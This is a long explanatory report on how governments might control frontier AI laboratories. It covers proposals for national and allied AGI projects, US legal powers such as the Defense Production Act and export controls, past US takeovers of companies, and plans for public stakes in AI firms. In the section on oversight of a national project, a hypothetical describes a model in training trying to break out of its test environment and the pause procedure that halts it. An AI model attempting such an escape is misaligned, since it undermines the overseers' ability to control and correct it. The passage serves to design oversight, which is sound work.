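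The government could reduce the danger with rules that let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and that forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the government could repeal any it found inconvenient, or ignore them once the project was powerful enough. Private companies have a commercial reason to share their models, since a company that hoards them loses business to its competitors.

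Barnett and Scher question whether keeping several developers would be safer. They expect AI to produce enormous economic inequality even then, and someone trying to seize power could still use extortion or other methods that don't require a monopoly. Belfield adds that power over AI is already concentrated, so a merger might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. That is a smaller change than going from an open market to a monopoly, but the final step to a single project matters most for the risk of a coup, because it removes the last independent check.

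### Brakes for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize. Drawing on interviews with experts, she asks what would make a national project less dangerous if the government built one, and proposes seven features:

- **Reporting.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a danger list. An emergency channel reaches the president, and staff can dissent anonymously through a representative.
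- **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run.
- **A board.** Civilian technical experts can block the training or internal use of a model, under powers granted by Congress.
- **Audit.** One team checks whether the safety measures work, and a separate team only estimates the probability of catastrophe.
- **Diplomacy.** A geopolitics division prepares for events such as stolen weights, a foreign threat of attack or an attempt to seize power inside the project.
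- **Verification.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI.
- **Limits on automation.** The board decides how much of the research AI systems may carry out.

Suppose an engineer sees a model in training try to break out of its test environment. She tells a duty officer, who halts the run. The officer has no contact with the model, so it cannot manipulate him. The engineer then has perhaps an hour to justify the halt in writing to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether training resumes. A saboteur could abuse this procedure to halt training, but only briefly, because longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

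The board would also control routine progress. The technical team would have to present a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe) before and after the main training run, before internal use, and before a model gets access to new systems. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a sound safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects the project would have to pause.

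This board would be much stronger than the one the Manhattan Project had. In 1945 a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb. But a president who had started an AI project to beat China would have to sign a law that let a group of experts stop it. The board would also judge only technical safety. It would have no authority to object if a model worked as its makers intended and a president planned to use it against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal, so the proposal does not answer Forethought's main objection.

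### Sharing control with allies

An allied project is meant partly to answer that objection, because foreign governments would have their own reasons to stop an American president from misusing the project. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of particle accelerators too expensive for any one of them. Belfield thinks the comparison holds for cost but not for membership. CERN can include rival states because its research has little military use, but an AI project could not safely admit China.

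He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter program. The United States leads it, an American company builds the plane, and allies help pay in return for different levels of access. The program is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. In an AI version, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and Britain and Canada would contribute researchers. The partners would begin with a pilot and pay for one generation of models at a time. If it went well, they would draw in the private laboratories by giving the project first claim on the best chips.

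Belfield argues that a project including several allies and companies would frighten rivals less, because an American president could not easily persuade these partners to join a secret surprise attack. Yet he expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult its partners. They could object or leave, but leaving would be hard for countries that depend on the United States for defense.

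Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project that would give the allies votes. Its model is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the Manhattan Project and CERN are poor guides because AGI, like Intelsat's satellites, would have mainly commercial uses.

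The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold 15 percent. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders would together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

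The founders would also be able to physically enforce the agreement. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could disable the project's data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. Forethought concedes that the US government might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

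### What the verdicts depend on

Forethought's 2024 analysis concludes, with much uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. This conclusion depends on the government being willing and able to secure and regulate several companies. It also reflects the researchers' belief that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who thought it was 50 percent might accept more risk of dictatorship in exchange for a better chance of stopping in time.

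Barnett and Scher do think that risk is very high, but they reject both a national project and the status quo, and call for an international halt. Their conclusion assumes that learning to control AI will take years or decades. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also wants governments to prevent AGI rather than choose who builds it, by setting legal limits on the computing power developers may use. This can work only if computing power remains a good measure of what a model can do and other countries eventually adopt similar limits.

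In arguing for an allied project, Belfield assumes that better models will keep requiring vastly more computing power, until almost no company can pay for it. Investors have not reached that limit yet. Even if they do, there might be room for more than one project. Forethought notes that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive.

The Intelsat plan matters most if AI suddenly starts improving itself very quickly, because the first project to build AGI might then become something like a world government. Its author tentatively favored the plan. He has since become more hesitant because he expects a less dramatic acceleration and thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

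Forethought also argues that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. Both good versions need a competent government, whether to run one project or to regulate several, so a government that could not regulate the companies well would probably run a national project badly too.

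## Legal analysis: what US law lets the government do

A president who wanted control of an AI laboratory would need legal authority to read its test results, use its computers, decide who may have its models, or take over the company. Existing statutes cover some of these steps, but Congress wrote most of those statutes for other purposes, such as steel production in the Korean War, and courts have rarely ruled on how they apply to AI. Most of this section therefore describes lawyers' arguments about untested questions, and legal authority is a poor guide to what a government will do.

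### The Defense Production Act

The president can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) without declaring an emergency. The president need only judge that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which the Act defines to include energy, critical infrastructure and disaster response. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses that the law is not limited to military equipment and could have substantial uses in AI.

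The Defense Production Act's mildest power, in Title VII, is to demand information. Officials can require reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used this title to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including how they protected the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. No court decided whether a law meant for administering defense production and surveying industry could be used to require regular reports on the safety of commercial products.

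Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the stronger powers. The government can put its own orders ahead of every other customer's, which agencies do routinely, including for software. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks appropriate. Officials used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former military judge cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Read literally, the allocation power could let a president move chips or data center space from one laboratory to a more cooperative one. jhallard expects that a laboratory could use an existing data center within weeks of receiving it, while new chip orders would take months or years to make a difference.

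How far Title I reaches depends on what the government asks for. Take Larkfield, the imaginary laboratory from earlier, and suppose its contracts forbid customers to use its model in autonomous weapons. Three demands from the Pentagon would have very different prospects in court:

- **Faster access.** The Pentagon wants Larkfield to serve it before other customers, on the usual terms. This is clearly lawful.
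- **Different terms.** The Pentagon wants the same model without the ban on autonomous weapons. It would say that the product is unchanged and that the Act lets the president set conditions. Larkfield would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause tilts this question slightly toward the government.
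- **A different model.** The Pentagon wants Larkfield to retrain the model so that it stops refusing military tasks. This looks much more like a new product. Federal regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can override that. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

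The nearest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act (DPA). But according to an expert in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, the government has never used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026 but apparently dropped the threat within days, as Lawfare reported.

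Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier laboratory, but its chief executive would take the risk of prison seriously. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a restraining order, which it might get within days. The Act protects a company that complies from lawsuits by customers whose orders it sets aside to do so.

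The president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, essential to defense, and impossible to obtain otherwise without serious disruption. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending rewrite of the law that would add a time limit. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would cap such control at one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that the extension is essential. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new session opens on January 3, 2027.

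Most of the DPA is also temporary. A clause in the Congressional Record (2026) moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The law containing that clause also funds federal agencies until December 11, and Congress had not extended it as of December 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The next funding bill may well renew the DPA too. The DPA has lapsed twice in the past forty years, for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and briefly in late 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Some provisions never expire, including the power to block foreign investments and the rules for voluntary agreements among companies, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump chose to use such agreements in June 2026 to speed up weapons production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump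 Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026).

The DPA does not let the president take over a company. The original 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the powers to set prices and settle labor disputes.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a license for exports that bear on national security or foreign policy. This power does not depend on an emergency and has no expiration date. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. This is called a deemed export. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees but covers people on work visas, such as a Canadian engineer working for a US company.

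The department normally imposes controls by publishing rules. It can also send a single company a letter requiring a license for particular exports, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published a rule for the whole industry. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied a similar technique to models.

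Criminal penalties for violating export controls run up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, and the Commerce Department can bar an offender from exporting. Companies also have less recourse than usual because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which businesses usually sue federal agencies. A laboratory could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond what the export law allows.

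The law's main limit is that it covers only transfers to foreigners, so it gives the department no authority over an American company that trains a model and offers it only to Americans. In practice, separating foreign users from American ones is hard. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that companies may have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that sends prompts to a restricted model, since a foreign employee might be using the model through one of them. A laboratory that cannot check its users' nationality may have to withdraw the model altogether, so an export control can also cut off American users.

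It is also unclear whether letting a foreign customer use a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on an American server, and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated remote computing as a service, not as an export of the software. In 2024 the House passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export control law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

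Export controls generally do not cover published information. The Commerce Department first listed model weights as a controlled item in a January 2025 rule, which exempted weights that developers had already made public. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. To stop a company from publishing weights, the government would need to act before publication, and would then face the free-speech objections discussed below.

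### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has stricter conditions for its use. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents use this power mainly for sanctions. Violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as export violations.

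Under IEEPA, a president could probably forbid laboratories from serving Chinese companies or taking money from a particular foreign fund. The law would be much harder to apply to a contract between Larkfield and a customer in Ohio. Government lawyers might argue that a laboratory with foreign shareholders is property in which foreigners have an interest, but no court has ruled on that argument for an AI company, and courts may not be receptive to it. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he based on IEEPA, and Rozenshtein takes this as evidence that judges are skeptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The same skepticism could lead courts to reject an ambitious reading of the DPA.

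Congress also exempted informational materials from IEEPA in 1988 and broadened the exemption in 1994. The president may not use the act to regulate the import or export of books, films, news feeds and similar material in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a separate law on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

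A laboratory could claim the same protection. A chatbot's answers seem to qualify more easily than its weights, because people read the answers, while the weights work more like a machine part. The exemption does not cover exports already controlled on certain national security grounds, so the Commerce Department might be able to weaken a laboratory's claim by controlling the weights first.

### Invention secrecy

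The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defense agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the danger continues. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors can claim compensation for damage an order causes. The Patent Office counted a little over 6,000 orders in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals.

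This would be a strong tool if laboratories patented their most important methods. But a laboratory can keep a training method secret instead, and people don't usually patent weights. If Larkfield never files an application, the Patent Office has nothing to review. The law on nuclear weapons goes much further, because it can make information secret from the moment anyone creates it, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

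### The steel seizure case

None of these statutes lets the president simply take over a laboratory, so he might claim that his constitutional role as commander in chief is enough. President Truman tried this in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' own presidents stayed on as managers for the government. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that neither gave Truman that authority.

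Courts now rely mostly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest. A DPA order that put the Pentagon first in Larkfield's queue would qualify.
2. **Congress has said nothing.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events more than on theory. An example might be an order to move Larkfield's weights to a federal data center for a week while foreign hackers were inside its network.
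3. **Congress has opposed the action, openly or by implication.** The president can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize plants and Truman had not followed them.

Seizing a laboratory would probably meet the same objection as seizing the steel mills. Congress once gave the president broad power to requisition property for defense, then let it expire but left some narrower powers in place. Under the selective service law, for instance, the president can take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose model that runs on rented servers does not fit that description well.

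Government lawyers could argue that the DPA, IEEPA and the export law together show that Congress wants the president to have wide control over strategic technology. They could cite a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court upheld President Carter's settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, even though no statute clearly authorized all of it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar deals. The argument is weaker for control of a domestic company than for a diplomatic settlement, but judges might be reluctant to reject it during a war.

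A delayed ruling would harm an AI laboratory more than it harmed the steel companies. The Court decided the steel case eight weeks after the seizure, and the companies got their mills back intact. Officials could copy a model's weights in far less time. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but they would still know what they had learned from using the model, and the laboratory might already have lost researchers and customers.

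### What the government would have to pay

The government must pay for property it takes, even when a statute authorizes the taking, but it may pay afterward. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which usually means what a willing buyer would have paid on the date of the taking.

Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion by mid-2026. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $1.1 trillion of ordinary defense spending and another $350 billion through a separate party-line bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Congress had approved neither request by mid-November. The table compares those requests with the cost of buying Anthropic for $900 billion, assuming for illustration that the government borrows at 4.5 percent.

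| | Cost | Share of $1.1 trillion | Share of $1.45 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $900 billion | 82% | 62% |
| 51 percent of the shares | $459 billion | 42% | 32% |
| Interest on the full price, per year | $40.5 billion | 4% | 3% |

So buying one laboratory would cost most of a year's defense budget. That would be a serious obstacle to a quick or quiet takeover, but the government could borrow the money, and the annual interest would be less than the $47 billion the administration requested for various munitions. The government would also own a company with revenue. Buying earlier would have cost less. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* described Anthropic as a $380 billion company, which would be 35 percent of the same $1.1 trillion budget.

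A court might not accept the investors' figure. Investors in a funding round buy a small block of shares, often with special rights, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares can overstate what the whole company would sell for. On the other hand, compensation depends on the company's value on the day the government takes it. If jhallard is right that researchers and customers would then leave, the Treasury would have paid full price for a laboratory that was losing its lead.

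The government could pay less by taking less. The Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would probably owe Larkfield something for copying its weights, but Larkfield would still have a copy and could keep selling access. A temporary takeover would also be cheaper than a purchase, though it might cost more than rent. After the Army temporarily took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, the Court held that the owners were owed payment for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant.

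Regulation costs the government even less. If the Commerce Department refuses Larkfield an export license, it normally owes the company nothing, even if the refusal destroys much of the company's value. Owners can win compensation for a regulation only in unusual cases, such as when it leaves their property with almost no economic use. This gives officials a financial reason to prefer soft nationalization. A government could also abuse the rule by restricting a laboratory until its price fell and then buying it. The owners would argue that the restrictions were part of the taking and that the court should ignore their effect on the price, but they would have to prove the connection.

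### Code and weights as speech

Laboratories could also invoke the First Amendment. Since the Bernstein ruling on encryption in the 1990s, several federal courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. But the courts have not given it full protection. In 2001 an appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

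Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read, and people who download them usually want to run the model, not to learn its maker's opinions. The strongest claim to protection would come from a researcher who wants to publish weights so that others can study them. A license requirement would block that publication in advance, and American courts are especially hostile to such prior restraint. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

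Forced retraining raises a different problem because it could compel a company to express values it rejects. An order to make a model stop refusing to help with mass surveillance could do this if the company expresses its values in deciding how the model should behave. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which recognized that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression. But several justices questioned how far that principle extends to algorithms, and Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

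An AI laboratory could persuade a court that its model is speech and still lose. In the 2025 TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court assumed that the law affected free expression but upheld it, largely because the justices deferred to the government's judgment about the danger from China. Courts would probably show similar deference if the government could point to a model's use in cyberattacks.

### What needs an act of Congress

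| Measure | Can the president act under existing law? |
|---|---|
| Demand information about training and tests | Probably, while the DPA is in force |
| Put federal orders first | Yes, while the DPA is in force |
| Override a laboratory's terms of use | Disputed |
| Force a laboratory to retrain a model | Probably not |
| Keep foreigners from using a model | Probably, but untested for use over the internet |
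| Require a license for all frontier training or domestic release | No |
| Seize a laboratory | No, apart from narrow powers that fit AI badly |

A planned purchase would also need money that Congress has approved for the purpose. The president's powers are therefore weakest over development inside the United States, where a government would most need control, judging by the race models in earlier sections. His powers over use and release are stronger, mainly because frontier models have foreign users.

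These limits matter less if a company gives in before a case reaches court. Rozenshtein suggests that the uncertainty may itself be useful to the government, since a threat only has to be credible enough to change a company's behavior. The limits would also matter less if a crisis persuaded Congress to pass new laws. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government will change the rules when the stakes are high enough. Congress can change statutes, but not the duty to pay compensation or the protection of speech. From January 3, 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers, Trump would need their votes for any new power over the laboratories.

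## Government takeovers of companies, and proposed stakes in AI laboratories

The US government has taken over private businesses several times since 1917, usually during a war or a financial crisis and usually with the approval of Congress. It gave most of the businesses back within five years. The second Trump administration has instead bought shares in companies that were not about to collapse. In 2026, politicians, executives and commentators proposed that the public own part of the AI laboratories too.

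### Seven American cases

| Business | Trigger | Legal form | Duration | Compensation | Return to private hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Wartime freight jams | Proclamation under a 1916 law; Congress set the terms in 1918 | 26 months, 1917–20 | Yearly rent based on earlier income | Full return to the owners |
| Telephone and telegraph | Threat of a wartime strike | Resolution of Congress, then proclamation | 12 months, 1918–19 | Contract covering AT&T's interest and dividends | Full return to the owners |
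| Radio (RCA) | Fear of British control | Navy persuasion and a private purchase | Navy ran stations 1917–20 | General Electric paid for the British shares | RCA private from the start |
| Airport security | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Act of Congress; federal staff replaced contractors | Since 2002 | None for lost business | Private screeners at a few airports |
| AIG (insurance) | Near-collapse | Federal Reserve loan in return for 79.9% of the company | 2008–12 | Old shareholders kept about a fifth at first | Treasury sold its shares |
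| General Motors | Near-collapse | Rescue loans, then bankruptcy; 61% federal stake | 2009–13 | Nothing for old shareholders | Treasury sold its shares |
| Intel | No emergency | Federal grants exchanged for 9.9% of the shares | Since August 2025 | $8.9 billion, already awarded | No exit date |

In late 1917, loaded freight cars were backed up for miles behind the eastern ports, and competing railroads did not coordinate well enough to clear them. President Wilson put his Treasury secretary in charge of the whole rail network. Most of the companies' managers kept their jobs, but they now ran the lines as one system and moved war freight first. The government lost more than a billion dollars on the arrangement. After the war, the railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress refused.

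The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, ran the telephone and telegraph networks for a year. He had wanted a public telephone system since before the war, but his contract guaranteed AT&T its usual dividend, and he approved higher long-distance rates. AT&T fared well in the takeover, which fits Stigler's theory of regulation better than the idea of a state imposing its will.

The radio case is the closest of the seven to AI because the government worried about who would control a strategic technology. The Navy had run most American radio stations during the war and hoped to keep them, but Congress refused. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British Marconi company, which already controlled the largest American radio firm. Navy officers asked General Electric not to sell. General Electric instead bought out the British shares in that firm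 and formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which limited foreigners to a fifth of its stock and let a government representative attend board meetings. The Navy had kept the technology in American hands without owning the company, but it had to accept a private firm that dominated long-distance radio.

In 2001 Congress took over airport security screening, but not the companies that had been doing it. The government hired its own screeners, and when one contractor sued over the business it had lost, the courts awarded it nothing. The same approach to AI would mean building a federal laboratory and closing the frontier market to private ones. That would be much harder, because AI researchers take far longer to train than luggage screeners, who can learn the job in weeks.

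The government took shares in AIG and General Motors as part of rescuing them, and it replaced both chief executives. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* points out that the government said at the outset it would sell its shares once the companies were stable. It made a profit on AIG and lost more than $10 billion on General Motors. AIG's former chief executive sued over the loan terms on behalf of shareholders. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand stock in return for the loan, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without it. An appeals court later threw out the claim.

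The US government took a stake in Intel even though the company was not about to collapse. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said that days later he suggested to Tan that Intel give the government 10 percent of the company, and that Tan agreed, CBS News reports. The government paid with $5.7 billion of unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Intel described the stake in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government may buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories,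 an option that probably constrains Intel's plans more than the shares do.

### How far the pattern carries over

In six of the seven cases, something had gone wrong or officials saw a specific threat. Networks had jammed, workers were about to strike, a foreign buyer was ready to make a purchase, terrorists had attacked, or a company was days from bankruptcy. For Aschenbrenner's forecast to come true, officials would have to act on a danger that is still mostly in the future. Only the radio case is close to this, and even there the officers were reacting to a particular sale.

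Congress usually approved takeovers beforehand or soon after. Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the best-known exception. The government also took over businesses that it could run much as their owners had. Railroads changed little during their 26 months of federal control, from 1917 to 1920, but a laboratory that stopped developing new models for that long would miss several generations of them.

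Government takeovers do not always end quickly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under federal control 17 years after their regulator took charge. Their profits had become useful to the Treasury, and Congress could not agree on what should replace the two companies. The government might find a profitable AI laboratory just as hard to give up.

These cases don't establish how likely the government is to take over an AI laboratory. The list leaves out wars and crises in which the government did not take over companies, such as the 2020 pandemic. It also leaves out industries whose products officials considered too dangerous for private companies to control. Nuclear technology is the main American example.

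### A count of expropriations abroad

In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tried to count every case between 1960 and 1976 in which a developing country forced foreign investors to give up a business. He included formal nationalization, seizure outside the law, forced sales, and contracts renegotiated under pressure. If a country took several firms in one industry in the same year, he counted one act, so that a single decree against thirty banks would not dominate the data.

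Kobrin found 511 acts of expropriation, affecting 1,535 firms in 76 countries. Most governments took over only particular industries. Mines, oil fields, utilities and banks were more likely to be taken than factories, and factories with mature technology were more likely to be taken than those that relied on continuing research. This is probably because a government can seize a mine and keep the ore, but may lose the research if it seizes a business that depends on it. The finding supports jhallard's argument about laboratories, though it comes from a very different setting.

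In a 1984 follow-up, Kobrin reported that the number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975 and had fallen to 17 by 1979. Michael Minor extended the count in 1994 and found fewer than twenty between 1980 and 1992. Kobrin attributed the decline to governments having learned to get what they wanted from foreign companies through taxes and regulation, without needing to own them. Convergence Analysis predicts much the same for AI. Other causes may have mattered, including the debt crisis of the 1980s, which made poor countries anxious to attract investors.

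Kobrin's count offers little direct evidence about whether the US government would take over OpenAI, because it covers foreign firms in poor countries, where the owners had few political allies. It applies better to a data center that an American company builds abroad. The host government could seize the building and the chips, but it would not get the laboratory's researchers.

### Trump's interest in public stakes

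The administration's shareholdings grew quickly after Intel. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute count of stakes in roughly 20 companies in June 2026. Cato counted 41 by December. Mint put the total cost at about $30 billion in October. By then the government's $8.9 billion Intel holding had been worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Trump had said in May that he should have asked for more of the company.

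On June 5, 2026, he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies as well and make the public a partner in their success. He thought people would like AI better if they profited from it. His own supporters had attacked AI companies for months, and many blamed them for lost jobs. Five days later he said he would soon meet 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

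Alex Karp of Palantir had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", and complained that too many of them thought it could never happen in America. He advised them to stop crediting AI for layoffs that had other causes, arguing that every such boast won support for Senator Bernie Sanders. Karp has a commercial interest in persuading Silicon Valley to work with the military, so his warning is weak evidence of what officials intend. But it suggests that at least one executive close to the government considered the threat worth planning for.

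By early December the government had bought into makers of chips, magnets and quantum computers, but published accounts of its holdings named no AI laboratory. One obstacle is that the government acquired its Intel stake by converting grants into shares, and it has no comparable grants to convert at most other AI companies. In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, though he had not yet raised the idea with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026) noted that the mechanism was unclear because Nvidia had received no similar funding. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, remarked that such a stake would not be free-market capitalism, but that the country had long since moved away from that.

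India's government gives domestic AI developers public money and access to computing power through the IndiaAI Mission. Kalash cites reports that the state could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return, though this was still only a possibility in July 2026. Kalash thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that the public may claim part of a company that builds its model on public computers.

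A government that has given a laboratory nothing can get shares in it only by buying them, taking them through a tax, as Senator Sanders proposed, or receiving them as a gift, as Altman proposed.

### A tax paid in stock

Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced his plan at the start of June and released a bill's text on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. If Larkfield had 100 million shares, it could give the public half the company by issuing 100 million new ones to a federal fund. A founder who owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent, but no cash would leave the company, so it could still pay for its next data center.

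Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the other main provisions:

- A company with other lines of business must separate its AI operations, and only those are taxed.
- The president appoints the fund's seven board members, and the Senate confirms them.
- The fund may never sell the shares.
- Each year Congress may spend an amount equal to 5 percent of their average market value on dividends to the public and on needs such as housing and health care.
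- The fund may not bail out AI companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, so an annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion. Sanders expected the first payments to be about $1,000 per person, which would cost around $340 billion and leave almost nothing for housing or health care. Because the fund could not sell shares, the money would have to come from company dividends. Private shareholders would receive half of those dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders conceded that many AI firms were not yet profitable.

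The fund's shares would carry votes, and he also wants its board to be able to stop developments that harm people, such as widespread job losses. A holder of half the votes can normally block any shareholder resolution, and this board would hold half the votes at every large American AI company. The president would choose its members. That is close to the concentration of power that Forethought fears from a single national project, even though the companies would stay separate. The main check is Senate confirmation, which is weak if the president's party controls the Senate.

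The tax would also face a constitutional challenge. Governments normally owe no compensation for taxes, but the companies would argue that taking half their stock is a seizure of property, which does require compensation. They might also argue that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it expires with that Congress. Sanders could reintroduce it under Democratic majorities, but Trump would still have to sign it. In June, Trump appeared to agree with Sanders on giving the public a share of the profits, but not on creating a board that could overrule the companies.

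### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders wrote his bill. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund". The 5 percent plan reported in July was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

*OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) calculates that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans, and a 5 percent annual payout would give each person roughly $6 a year. Even if several other companies joined, the dividend would be too small to replace anyone's lost wages.

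The offer makes more sense as political protection. The government had just held up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that the tie could shield OpenAI from later regulation. A company worth $852 billion might reasonably give up 5% of itself to avoid losing half. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), argues that Trump was demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Either account could explain why OpenAI made the offer, and both could be true.

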